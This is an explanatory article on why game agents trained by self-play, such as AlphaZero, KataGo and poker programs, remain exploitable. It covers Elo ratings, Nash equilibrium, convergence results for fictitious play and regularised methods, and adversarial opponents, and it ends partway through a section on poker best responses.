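# Why agents trained by self-play keep exploitable blind spots

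## Self-play, ratings and exploitability

In self-play, a game-playing program trains by playing against its current self or earlier copies of itself and learning from the results. It needs the rules and a lot of computing power, but no teacher or collection of expert games. The method became famous through Go, the East Asian board game in which the best humans stayed ahead of computers for almost two decades longer than in chess. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. AlphaGo had first learned from records of human games, but its successor AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone. In 2017 DeepMind generalised the method into AlphaZero, which surpassed the best humans in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go.

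Strong programs trained by self-play can lose to otherwise weak opponents. KataGo, a free Go program that David Wu first released in 2019, beats top professionals, but in 2022 a version of it repeatedly lost to an opponent that most amateurs can defeat.

### Zero-sum games and policies

Chess, shogi and Go are two-player zero-sum games. If a win counts +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, the two players' results always add up to zero. They are also games of perfect information, meaning that both players see the whole position. Two-player poker is zero-sum too, but each player holds cards that the other cannot see, which matters a good deal for what self-play can guarantee.

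A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its moves, and it gives each legal move in a position a probability. In chess, a player loses nothing in principle by always choosing the same good move in a given position, but in rock-paper-scissors a player has to randomize, because any fixed choice is easy to beat.

One policy can play both sides of a symmetric game. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes swapping the roles in the description of the position, so that the opponent's pieces appear as the player's own, and feeding the result to the same policy. The opponent then becomes part of the learner's environment, and the game becomes an ordinary single-agent learning problem, except that the environment changes every time the policy does.

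### The AlphaZero training loop

Most modern Go programs follow the AlphaZero recipe that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) set out in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) compare the recipe's two parts to how a human plays, first having an intuition about which moves look good and then mentally simulating what would follow from each.

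A neural network supplies the intuition. It takes a position $s$ and gives two outputs,

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. The first output, $\mathbf{p}$, is a list of probabilities, one for each move, and the part of the network that produces it is the policy network. The second, $v$, is a single number between −1 and +1 that estimates the result of the game from this position, and it comes from the value network. In AlphaZero the two share most of their layers, so people often speak of one network with a "policy head" and a "value head".

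The agent simulates play with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of likely continuations. Each simulation starts at the current position and walks down the tree. At every step it favours moves that it has seldom tried, that the policy network rates as probable, and that have led to good values so far. When it reaches a position not yet in the tree, the value network scores that position, and the search averages the score into the value of every move that led there. A move's visit count is the number of times the search has passed through it, and the search in effect selects the move with the most visits.

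Training joins the two parts in a loop:

1. The network starts with random parameters, so the first games are close to random play.
2. In each position of a self-play game the search runs 800 simulations. The program turns the visit counts into a list of probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and draws its move from that list. The same network and the same search choose for both sides. Some random noise on the network's probabilities at the start of each search makes it look now and then at moves that the network rates poorly.
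3. When the game ends, the rules give its result $z$: +1, 0 or −1.
4. An optimiser adjusts the parameters so that $v$ moves towards $z$ and $\mathbf{p}$ moves towards $\boldsymbol{\pi}$.
5. The next games use the new parameters.

The quantity that step 4 reduces is

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the result. If the value network gave a position 0.6 and the player went on to lose, the term is $(-1-0.6)^2 = 2.56$. The second term grows when the policy network gives little probability to moves the search visited often. The last term keeps the parameters from growing too large.

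The loop works because a search usually finds better moves than the raw network does. The policy network improves by copying the search, and the better network then guides the next search to even better moves. Gleave and colleagues add that self-play supplies a natural curriculum, since the opponent is always exactly as strong as the learner. But the loop has no outside check. The policy network copies a search that it guides itself, and the value network learns to predict the results of games between copies of one agent.

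DeepMind ran this loop at a scale few others could afford, using 5,000 specialised processors to generate the games. AlphaZero learned Go from 21 million self-play games in 34 hours and chess from 44 million in nine. Its chess version overtook Stockfish, then the reigning computer champion, after four hours. The fully trained versions then played 100-game matches at one minute a move. The chess version won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none, and the shogi version won 90 against the champion program Elmo, drew two and lost eight. The Go version won 60 games to 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, though DeepMind had trained its strongest Go programs for far longer.

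During these matches AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 70 million. Silver and colleagues say the network compensates for this by steering the search towards the most promising lines. The search therefore depends heavily on the network's judgement and gives little attention to a move that the network rates as hopeless.

AlphaGo Zero generated its self-play games with the best network so far, and a new network replaced it only after winning 55% of their games. AlphaZero dropped this test and always plays with the latest parameters. Murphy warns that training against only the current version can cause overfitting, where the agent learns habits that suit that one opponent. He recommends drawing opponents from stored past versions, which makes the agent more robust, though he adds that it remains exploitable.

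### Elo ratings

Developers usually report progress in self-play as an Elo rating, the system that chess federations use to rank players. Each player gets one number, fitted to past results, and the difference between two numbers predicts the score between the two players. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the ratings of A and B, the expected score of A (counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½) is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}} .$$

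A player rated 200 points above the opponent should score $1/(1+10^{-0.5})$, or about 76%. (Silver and colleagues print the formula with $e$ in place of 10, which would turn the same gap into 62%. This looks like a slip, since they fitted their ratings with a standard program and anchored them to published values.)

The formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings. If A is rated 200 points above B, and B 200 above C, then A is 400 above C and should score 91% against C. The formula therefore can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Suppose three players of rock-paper-scissors always choose rock, always paper and always scissors, and each plays the others equally often. Their records are identical, so they get the same rating, and the formula predicts an even score in every pairing, although one of the two players wins every round.

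A rating also depends on who played in the games used to calculate it. DeepMind based AlphaZero's training curves on tournaments, played at one second a move, among successive versions of AlphaZero and one outside program for each game. The curves therefore measure AlphaZero's strength against other versions of itself and one other opponent, none of which had trained to beat it. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, reasonably reads the curves, as is usual, as showing that AlphaZero became stronger than the other programs entirely through self-play.

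### Best response, Nash equilibrium and exploitability

Game theory has a different yardstick, which asks how badly an agent could do against the worst possible opponent. Write $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ for the average result of player 1 when the players use policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. Player 2 gets the negative of it. A best response to $\pi_2$ is the policy that scores highest against it, with $\pi_2$ held fixed:

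$$\mathrm{BR}(\pi_2) = \arg\max_{\pi_1'} J(\pi_1', \pi_2).$$

A best response may be a terrible policy against anyone else. It only has to beat this one opponent.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which each policy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing policy alone. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in two-player zero-sum games in table form, such as rock-paper-scissors, the highest average payoff player 1 can guarantee is also the lowest that player 2 can hold player 1 to. This payoff is called the value of the game. A player who follows an equilibrium policy gets at least the value on average, whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each option with probability 1/3, and the value is 0. Most experts believe that perfect play in chess leads to a draw, which would also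 make its value 0, but nobody has proved it.

Exploitability measures how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium. In Murphy's definition it is the average of two numbers: $g_1$, what a best response earns against player 2, and $g_2$, what a best response earns against player 1. In symbols,

$$g_1 = \max_{\pi} J(\pi, \pi_2), \qquad g_2 = \max_{\pi}\big[-J(\pi_1, \pi)\big], \qquad \text{exploitability} = \tfrac{1}{2}(g_1 + g_2).$$

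$g_2$ has a minus sign because $J$ is player 1's result and player 2 gets the negative. The average is zero exactly when the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

Take a player who chooses rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each. An opponent can reply in three ways, with these average scores per round:

| Reply | against rock (50%) | against paper (25%) | against scissors (25%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
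| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +0.25 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.25 |

The best response to the rock-heavy policy is to play paper every time, which gains an average of a quarter of a point per round. The formula averages the gains available against the two seats. If both seats use the rock-heavy policy, the result is ½(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25. If only one does and the other plays the equilibrium, the result is ½(0.25 + 0) = 0.125.

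The player who always chooses paper is far more exploitable than the rock-heavy victim. Anyone who always chooses scissors beats it in every round, so its exploitability is 1, four times the victim's. The victim in turn beats the player who always chooses scissors, by an average of a quarter of a point per round. So paper beats the victim, the victim beats scissors, and scissors beats paper, which makes these strategies non-transitive. The equilibrium player breaks even on average against all three, as any unexploitable player must in this game.

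For rock-paper-scissors the whole calculation fits in a small table, but Go has far too many positions for that. *Learning to Play* puts the number of positions at about $10^{47}$ for chess and $10^{71}$ for shogi, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) cites roughly $10^{172}$ for Go. AlphaZero's 21 million training games contained some billions of positions, a tiny fraction of that number. Such programs therefore need function approximation, in which a neural network generalises from the positions seen in training, instead of a table with an entry for every position. For the same reason, nobody can compute a best response to a Go program exactly, so nobody knows any Go program's exploitability.

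Researchers can still find a lower bound on exploitability. They freeze the agent under attack, the victim, and train a second agent, the adversary, only to beat it. Suppose the adversary wins 75% of its games, playing both colours equally often. It then scores +0.5 on average, and because the value of the contest is 0 by symmetry, the victim's exploitability is at least 0.5. A true best response might score higher. If the adversary fails to win, that is only weak evidence that the victim is hard to exploit, since a better adversary may exist.

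### A few terms from Go

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones do not move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points directly next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent occupies the last liberty, the whole group is captured and removed. An eye is an empty space that a group surrounds. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both to capture it and can place only one stone at a time. A group without two eyes may still survive by capturing the stones around it before it is captured itself. The side that runs out of liberties first loses this race.

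### Strong against everyone but one

Perfect play in Go is out of reach, so, as Wang and colleagues point out, every Go program must have weak spots and therefore a positive exploitability. It would also be unsurprising if someone trained a better program that beat an older one. It is harder to explain why a successful adversary can take little computing power to train and play Go badly. Wang and colleagues build both features into their test of what counts as an attack. They track the computing power that the adversary needs, and they look for non-transitivity, as in rock-paper-scissors: the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats some ordinary opponent, and that opponent beats the adversary. Their adversary against KataGo meets this test, with human amateurs as the ordinary opponents.

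An agent that beats every known opponent can still lose to a weak player trained against it. Before these results, there was a decent argument that this could not happen, at least in a game like Go. In self-play, each side benefits from the other's mistakes, so training should find and remove any weakness that is easy to find. Wang and colleagues accept part of this argument, and for that reason expect the remaining weaknesses to be hard to discover. Idealised versions of self-play also provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. How reassuring this is depends on which of the idealised assumptions still hold for a neural network that learns from a finite number of games against itself.

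## Rock-paper-scissors and small poker games: when self-play provably converges

Several procedures closely related to self-play provably reach a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. The proofs do not cover the simplest procedure, in which an agent keeps adjusting its policy to beat its current self and then plays the latest version. In rock-paper-scissors, this procedure does not reach the equilibrium.

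### Gradient self-play in rock-paper-scissors

Write $x_R$, $x_P$ and $x_S$ for the probabilities that the agent gives to rock, paper and scissors. Against a copy of the agent, rock scores $x_S - x_P$ on average, since it beats scissors and loses to paper. Paper scores $x_R - x_S$ and scissors scores $x_P - x_R$. Gradient self-play adds a small multiple $\eta$ of each score to the matching probability:

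$$x_R \leftarrow x_R + \eta(x_S - x_P),\quad x_P \leftarrow x_P + \eta(x_R - x_S),\quad x_S \leftarrow x_S + \eta(x_P - x_R).$$

If $\eta = 0.2$ and the agent starts from the rock-heavy policy of the previous section (50% rock, 25% paper, 25% scissors), the first update moves probability from scissors to paper, giving 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors. As paper becomes more common, scissors begins to score well, and later rock does again.

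| Updates | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best response | Its gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Paper | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.20 | Scissors | 0.33 |
| 13 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.68 | Rock | 0.56 |

The policy circles the equilibrium and drifts away from it. If the policy and the equilibrium (one third each) are points a distance $d$ apart, each update moves the policy by $\sqrt{3}\,\eta d$ at right angles to the line between them. By Pythagoras, the new distance is $d\sqrt{1+3\eta^2}$, so with $\eta = 0.2$ the distance grows 5.8% per update. Smaller steps slow the growth but never reverse it. The fifteenth update would push the probability of paper below zero, so from then on the program has to cut it off at zero.

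Savcı (2026), in *GARIP*, ran gradient self-play on rock-paper-scissors for 5,000 steps and measured a final exploitability of 1.999. This figure adds the two players' gains, whereas the previous section averaged them, so the worst possible value in this game is 2. By the end, each player was choosing the same move almost every time.

The average of the policies is much less exploitable than the last policy because the phases of the cycle partly cancel. In the hand calculation, the first fifteen policies average about 26% rock, 38% paper and 36% scissors. A best response gains 0.12 against that average and 0.64 against the fifteenth policy. Several of the convergence proofs depend on this cancellation.

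### Fictitious play and Shapley's game

George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951. In every round, each player plays a best response to the mixture of the opponent's past choices.

If both players open with rock and keep their current choice whenever two options tie, they play rock once, paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times, and so on. After $n$ such runs they have played $T = 1 + \tfrac{3}{2}n(n-1)$ rounds, and a best response to the whole history gains $n/T$ per round. That is 0.13 after 46 rounds and about 0.008 after 10,000. In Savcı's experiment with fictitious play on this game, the gains summed over the two players were 0.0247 after 5,000 steps. The average per player was 0.012, which matches the formula.

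The runs never stop, but each takes up a smaller share of the history than the one before, so the overall frequencies settle at one third. Julia Robinson proved, also in 1951, that the average strategies converge to equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Ding (2026) notes in the doctoral thesis *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms to Foundation Models* that the time needed can grow exponentially with the number of actions.

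Robinson's theorem applies only to the average of a player's past choices. In any given round, a player using fictitious play still makes one predictable choice, and an opponent who foresaw it would win every time. To be safe, the player has to pick at random from all their past choices.

The zero-sum condition matters too. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley published a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which fictitious play does not converge. The winner gets 1 point and the loser gets 0, but both get 0 in a tie, so the two scores no longer add up to a constant. If one player opens with rock and the other with paper, the same tie-breaking rule as before produces runs of 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19, 29 and 44 rounds. Each run is roughly 1.5 times as long as the one before, so the latest run always makes up about a third of the history. The frequencies therefore keep swinging instead of settling at the only equilibrium,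 which is still to choose each option a third of the time.

### From a table to a network

Poker has a sequence of decisions, so a strategy needs action probabilities for every situation a player can tell apart. Game theorists call such a situation an information set. Two deals that differ only in the opponent's cards belong to the same information set.

Fictitious self-play, which Johannes Heinrich and colleagues introduced in 2015, extends Brown's idea to such games. It replaces the exact best response with reinforcement learning and trains the agent against the average of its opponent's past strategies. At each decision, the average must weight each past strategy by how often it reaches that decision. If one past strategy always raises on the first round and another almost never does, the average strategy after a raise should look mostly like the first one.

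Heinrich and David Silver replaced the tables with neural networks in 2016 and called the result neural fictitious self-play. One network learns a best response by trial and error. A second learns to imitate everything the first has done throughout training, so it approximates the average strategy and is the one to use in a real game. This avoids averaging the networks' parameters, which does not, in general, average their policies.

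Both methods still need the average policy. Most deep reinforcement learning programs keep only the newest network, as Savcı points out, so researchers have looked for methods whose latest policy converges without averaging.

### Regularised self-play and DeepNash

One way to stop the policy from spiralling outwards is to pull it back towards a reference policy, often called a magnet, at every step. In the rock-paper-scissors example, suppose the agent moves 10% of the way back to the uniform policy after each update. Together, the update and the pull multiply the distance from equilibrium by $1.058 \times 0.9 \approx 0.95$, so the policy spirals inwards, halving its distance about every fourteen updates.

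Magnetic mirror descent, or MMD, is a widely used method of this kind. Murphy gives its update for a single decision. The new policy $\pi$ is the one that maximizes

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a) \;-\; \alpha\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)} \;-\; \frac{1}{\eta}\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)} .$$

The first term is the expected result, where $q(a)$ is the value of action $a$. The second term grows as the policy moves away from the magnet $\rho$, and the third grows as the policy moves away from the previous policy. With a uniform magnet, the second term rewards randomness.

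A fixed magnet can keep the policy from reaching the equilibrium, because the policy settles where the pull of the game and the pull of the magnet balance. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a uniform magnet causes no error because the equilibrium is also uniform. But if a win with rock counted double, the equilibrium would be 25% rock, 50% paper and 25% scissors, and a uniform magnet would hold the policy away from it. To reach the true equilibrium, the program has to weaken the magnet gradually towards zero.

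DeepMind's DeepNash, which Julien Perolat and colleagues described in 2022, plays Stratego, a board game in which each player commands 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent can't see. Its method, regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), trains the agent in a modified game that penalises moving away from a reference policy. Once learning settles, the resulting policy becomes the new reference and training starts again. The reference moves closer to equilibrium each time, so the penalty does not have to fade. DeepNash learned entirely from self-play, used no search, and reached the all-time top three on the Gravon games platform. However, the convergence argument concerns idealised learning with exact values, and Stratego is far too large for anyone to compute how exploitable DeepNash is. In 2025 Samuel Sokota and colleagues reported a superhuman Stratego program that combines self-play with search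 during the game.

GARIP, Savcı's method, uses the running average of the agent's past policies as the magnet. Savcı proves that the latest policy converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium, and conjectures that with a weak pull it converges from any starting point. A strong pull can stop the policy before it reaches an equilibrium. In larger matrix games, the policy and its average sometimes matched too early, and exploitability stayed at about 0.1. The pull strength at which this happened fell from 0.2 in games with six options to 0.02, the method's default, in games with twelve.

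A moving magnet can also lag too far behind the policy being trained. Savcı trained networks on the Coin Game, a small two-player video game, and counted the runs in which a freshly trained opponent could profit from the final policy. When R-NaD's reference was updated every 200 steps, 10 of 40 runs failed this way, and with 800 steps 55% did. GARIP had no such failures at its default averaging rate but failed in 75% of runs at the slowest rate tried. Over all the settings tested, GARIP failed in 25% of runs and R-NaD in 32%, a difference within the statistical uncertainty. So regularisation can prevent the spiral, but only with suitable settings, and no theorem gives those settings for a network.

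### Kuhn poker and Leduc poker

Researchers test these methods on small poker games, where a computer can calculate the exact best response. In Kuhn poker, two players each put in one chip and receive one card from a three-card deck containing a jack, a queen and a king. They then play a single round of betting, in which a player can bet one more chip.

Even this game requires bluffing. In the equilibrium strategies that Harold Kuhn worked out in 1950, the first player can bluff by betting with the jack, the worst card, but must bet three times as often with the king. When the first player bluffs at this rate, a second player who holds the queen and faces a bet is up against a king three times out of four. Calling wins or loses two chips, for an average of $\tfrac14(2) - \tfrac34(2) = -1$. Folding also loses one chip, so the second player does equally well either way. If the first player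 bet every jack and every king, the second player should always call with the queen, because calling would break even on average. If the first player never bet a jack, the second player should always fold the queen, and the king would win less. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, list the whole family of equilibria, in which the first player bluffs with the jack anywhere from never to a third of the time and loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand.

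Leduc poker has six cards (two each of jack, queen and king), two rounds of betting and one shared, face-up card. It is still tiny compared with the poker people play, with 936 information sets by one count, or 288 when suits are ignored.

Savcı compared five methods on matrix games and on both poker games. The figures below add both players' gains, so lower is better and zero means an equilibrium. They measure the final policy in the matrix games and the average strategy in the poker games.

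| Method | Rock-paper-scissors | Random 10×10 games | Kuhn poker | Leduc poker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive self-play | 1.999 | 2.522 | 0.373 | 0.741 |
| Fictitious play | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.043 | not run |
| MMD, fixed magnet | 0.000 | 0.121 | 0.538 | 0.552 |
| R-NaD, reference updated at intervals | 0.001 | 0.094 | 0.301 | 0.227 |
| GARIP, running average | 0.0003 | 0.003 | 0.076 | 0.074 |

Naive self-play ends far from equilibrium in the matrix games, where all the other methods come much closer. The ranking of the regularised methods is less reliable, because the results come from a single-author preprint that promotes one of the methods, and each method ran at its default settings. Savcı says that tuning would probably close much of the gap between R-NaD and GARIP in poker, and that the R-NaD tested lacks the outer schedule DeepNash used. MMD kept its magnet at full strength throughout,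 which helps to explain why it did worse than naive self-play in Kuhn poker.

The Kuhn results come from a neural network. For Leduc, Savcı first tried networks trained by plain gradient steps, but the methods with magnets did not converge, so the Leduc comparison uses a table with exact values instead.

*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) identifies one reason why networks have trouble in such games. Standard methods usually estimate whether a move was better than average from what happened later in the game, including later moves that the players chose at random. This randomness fades as the policy improves in most single-agent problems, but it stays in a game with hidden information because the equilibrium itself is random.

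Their example is matching pennies, in which the first player wins if both coins show the same side and the second player wins otherwise. If the second player sees the first coin, the best reply is certain and the estimate has little noise. If the coin is hidden, the second player should choose heads half the time. Either choice by the first player is then worth exactly 0 on average, but each game ends in +1 or −1. The training signal is therefore positive or negative for a move that was neither good nor bad, even if the network's estimate of every position is perfect.

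Fan and Farina replace the sampled later moves with an average over all the moves the policy might have made. They tested this on three games with 23 to 52 million information sets each: versions of noughts and crosses and the connection game Hex that hide the opponent's moves, and a form of liar's dice. In all three, exact exploitability was more than 15% lower than with tuned rival methods. That is a useful reduction from a simple change, but the agents still don't reach equilibrium, and Fan and Farina say that no general convergence theorem covers their method once a network represents the policy.

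Murgoci and colleagues trained poker agents against a pool of the agents' strongest past versions. Their main agent also trained against earlier versions and deliberately weak opponents. To track the distance to equilibrium during training, they periodically had the agents play a computed equilibrium strategy. In Leduc poker, the agents' losses to it shrank steadily but never reached zero.

This measure is less strict than exploitability because an equilibrium player does not seek out weaknesses and gains only from mistakes that lose against the equilibrium strategy. In the previous section, the player who always chose paper broke even against the equilibrium player despite an exploitability of 1. An agent can therefore lose little to an equilibrium player and still lose heavily to an opponent trained to exploit it.

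### What the guarantees assume

Each convergence proof comes with conditions, and a program that uses a neural network usually breaks several of them at once.

| Method | What provably converges | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | The average of all past strategies | Two players, zero-sum, exact best responses |
| Counterfactual regret minimisation, the standard method in poker | The average strategy | Two players, zero-sum, a table with an entry for every information set |
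| Regularised policy gradient | An approximate equilibrium, in time polynomial in the number of states | Two players, zero-sum, regularisation of suitable strength |
| Nash value iteration, which solves a small matrix game at every state | An approximate equilibrium, with high probability | A table of values, and exploration that favours whatever the agent has rarely tried |

The averaged strategy is usually the first condition for convergence that self-play systems drop. AlphaZero always plays with its latest parameters and keeps no average. Neural fictitious self-play keeps one by training a network to imitate past behaviour, so any imitation error becomes part of the strategy.

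Another difficulty is computing accurate best responses. AlphaZero never computes one, since each round of training only slightly improves the network against its current self. Even a learner trained to find a best response may fall short. Ding tested this on two small random games with simultaneous moves, one with three states, three actions per player and three steps, and the other with six of each. A neural-network attacker trained for 30,000 games against an exact equilibrium strategy. It should have broken even, but it ended slightly behind despite the games' small size, at −0.027 in the first and −0.082 in the second.

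Ding also used several self-play methods to train networks on the same two games, then trained an attacker against each one. The figures are the attacker's best scores.

| Method | Smaller game | Larger game |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play (each side in turn learns a best response to the other) | 0.448 | 1.239 |
| Fictitious self-play | 0.379 | 0.694 |
| Neural fictitious self-play | 0.317 | 0.379 |
| Nash-DQN, a network version of Nash value iteration | 0.096 | 0.017 |

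The size of the games is unlikely to explain the poor results. Each agent trained for 50,000 games, and a table with an entry for every combination of state, step and actions would need only 1,296 entries for the larger game. Nash-DQN shows that a network can still come close to equilibrium when the algorithm solves for the equilibrium at every state. A method that loses its convergence guarantee may therefore still work, but its results have to be measured.

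The theorem behind Nash value iteration requires the agent to keep trying actions it knows little about. Ding's networks use a simpler rule, picking a random action a fixed share of the time, so strictly speaking the theorem does not cover them. Random moves rarely combine into a long, unusual plan, and nothing else in self-play leads the agent into situations that neither copy of it would choose.

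For example, when Ding used self-play on the Atari game *Boxing*, it sometimes produced an agent that stayed in a corner and avoided all contact. This policy does fairly well against an average opponent, which may not find the agent, but an attacker that had learned to reach the corner beat it heavily. A similar gap between the positions reached in self-play and those an attacker reaches appears with cyclic groups in Go.

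The last condition is that the program stores a separate entry for each position in a table, so correcting one entry leaves the others unchanged. A network uses the same parameters for every position, so correcting its output for one position changes its output for others, for better or worse. Most proofs include a step in which each value settles independently, and that step fails when parameters are shared. A network can therefore be wrong about a whole class of positions even when its average training error is tiny.

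### Why Go is different from poker

To play optimally, players must randomize their actions in rock-paper-scissors and poker, but not in chess and Go, because chess and Go are perfect-information games in which players take turns.

In a game of this kind with a finite number of positions, a best move exists in every position and a player can choose it every time. The argument works backwards from the end. In a position one move from the end, the player to move can compare the results directly. In a position two moves from the end, the player can compare positions whose values are now known, and so on back to the opening. An opponent who knew this strategy completely would gain nothing from the knowledge. (Go needs a rule against endless repetition for the argument to hold.)

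The same reasoning shows how self-play could converge in Go with unlimited resources. An agent that had a table entry for every position and visited each one repeatedly would learn the endings first, and the correct values would then spread backwards towards the opening. It would not need to average its strategies, and nothing in the game would force it to cycle.

Go programs can still cycle during training, because imperfect strategies can beat each other in a circle in any game. An agent that trains only to beat the latest version of itself may lose an old skill when its opponent no longer tests it. This happened on a large scale in training for StarCraft II and Dota 2, though both games have hidden information. In Go, cycling is a fault of the learning process, and better training could in principle remove it.

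Savcı offers some evidence on board games without hidden information. Savcı trained networks without search, then froze each one and trained a fresh opponent against it. In Connect Four, the fresh opponent won 79% of games against the naive self-play agent, 43% against GARIP and 44% against R-NaD. In Othello, it won 94% against naive self-play, 55% against GARIP and 67% against R-NaD. In Animal Shogi, a small version of shogi on a three-by-four board, the naive self-play agent was the hardest to beat. The fresh opponent won 25% of games against it, and it also won head-to-head matches against the regularised agents.

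Savcı reads this as a sign that naive self-play cycles in Connect Four and Othello but not in Animal Shogi, since the naive agent's weakness shrank steadily during training in Animal Shogi and hardly changed in the other two games. A flat training curve is weak evidence of cycling, because an agent that had stopped improving or was improving very slowly would produce the same curve, and these agents had only 1,000 training updates. In Hex on an 11-by-11 board, fresh opponents won about 90% of games or more against every method even after 10,000 updates, which Savcı attributes to a learner too weak for the game.

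## Poker programs, simulated wrestlers and an AlphaZero replica: strong records, exploitable play

Savcı froze each trained agent and then trained a new opponent to beat it. Researchers have run similar tests on much stronger agents since 2016. Several agents with excellent records did badly, and nothing in their ratings had indicated that they would.

### Why a rising Elo rating does not imply low exploitability

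Suppose self-play produces three successive versions of a program. Version 2 beats version 1 in 90% of games, version 3 beats version 2 in 90%, and version 1 beats version 3 in 90%. In a round-robin tournament each version scores 50%, so all three get the same rating, like three players who always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively.

Elo ratings would not capture which players beat which, even with more games. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues prove in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) that the ratings have settled exactly when each player's predicted total score equals its actual total, so very different sets of results can lead to identical ratings. They also prove that Elo can reproduce a set of win probabilities only if, for any three players A, B and C, the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A add up to 0. If each of those wins has a 90% probability, each log-odds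 is $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$, and they add up to 6.6.

The ring can produce a steadily rising rating. Suppose each version beats the one before it in 90% of games, and version 4 plays exactly like version 1. A 90% score corresponds to a gap of $400\log_{10}9 \approx 382$ points, so a developer who tests each version only against the one before it would report that version 4 is 1,145 points stronger than version 1.

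A full tournament among the four versions removes that illusion but creates another. Version 2 does well because it beats both version 1 and version 4, which are copies of each other. The best-fitting ratings put version 2 about 72 points above versions 1 and 4, and 144 above version 3. Elo therefore gives version 2 a 70% chance of beating version 3, but version 3 wins nine games in ten. Balduzzi and colleagues warn more generally that anyone can inflate an agent's rating by entering many copies of an opponent it beats.

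Every version loses 90% of its games against some other version, so each has an exploitability of at least 0.8, whatever its rating. A rating averages results over the opponents in the pool, while exploitability depends on the result against whichever possible opponent does best against the program. A program that beats 999 opponents and always loses to the thousandth scores 99.9%, but its exploitability is 1, the maximum.

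Balduzzi and colleagues propose a rating that can represent cycles, which they call multidimensional Elo, or mElo. In its simplest form each player $i$ has a rating $r_i$ and a point $(x_i, y_i)$ in the plane. The predicted probability that $i$ beats $j$ is

$$\hat p_{ij} = \sigma\big(r_i - r_j + x_i y_j - y_i x_j\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where one unit of $r$ equals about 174 Elo points. The extra term depends on the angle between the two players' points, and it changes sign when the players change places. The ring fits exactly if all three versions have the same $r$ and their points lie 120 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1.59. The extra term is then $1.59^2 \times \sin 120° \approx 2.2$, the log-odds of a 90% win. More complicated cycles need more coordinates per player.

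Balduzzi and colleagues tried this on published results for seven variants of AlphaGo and an older Go program, Zen. An AlphaGo variant with a value network, another with a policy network, and Zen formed a cycle. The table gives the win rate of the first-named program.

| Pairing | Actual | Elo | mElo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-network variant against policy-network variant | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy-network variant against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
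| Zen against value-network variant | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo ratings give the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. mElo's closer fit is less impressive than it looks, because it uses 24 numbers to describe only 28 pairings among eight programs, while Elo uses eight numbers.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that adding copies of agents can still manipulate mElo. Balduzzi and colleagues' second proposal, Nash averaging, avoids this problem. Two imaginary managers each pick a program, or a random mixture of programs, from the pool, and each wants their pick to win. The equilibrium of this game is a mixture that no other choice beats on average, and each program's rating is its average log-odds against that mixture. In the ring, each version gets a weight of one third. If someone enters a copy of one version, it and the original share that version's third,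 and no rating changes.

Elo remains the usual choice, and *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes it as widely used, including for ranking language models on the Chatbot Arena website. For exploitability, the choice of opponents matters more than the choice of formula, because all of these methods rely on the results of players who took part. Balduzzi and colleagues note that Nash averaging is only as good as its data. If none of the players can beat the champion, someone has to build an opponent that can.

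### Local best response against poker programs

Poker researchers were the first to do this on a large scale. In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players each hold two private cards, share up to five face-up cards and bet over four rounds, wagering as many of their remaining chips as they like. The limit version fixes the bet sizes, which leaves about $10^{14}$ decision points, few enough for researchers to calculate an exact best response. The no-limit version can have more than $10^{160}$.

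The strongest no-limit programs of the time therefore used a smaller version of the game, which grouped similar hands together and allowed only a few bet sizes. They approximated an equilibrium of this smaller game with counterfactual regret minimisation, a relative of self-play in which both players' strategies improve against each other over many rounds. During a match, they looked up the most similar situation in the smaller game and played the stored strategy.

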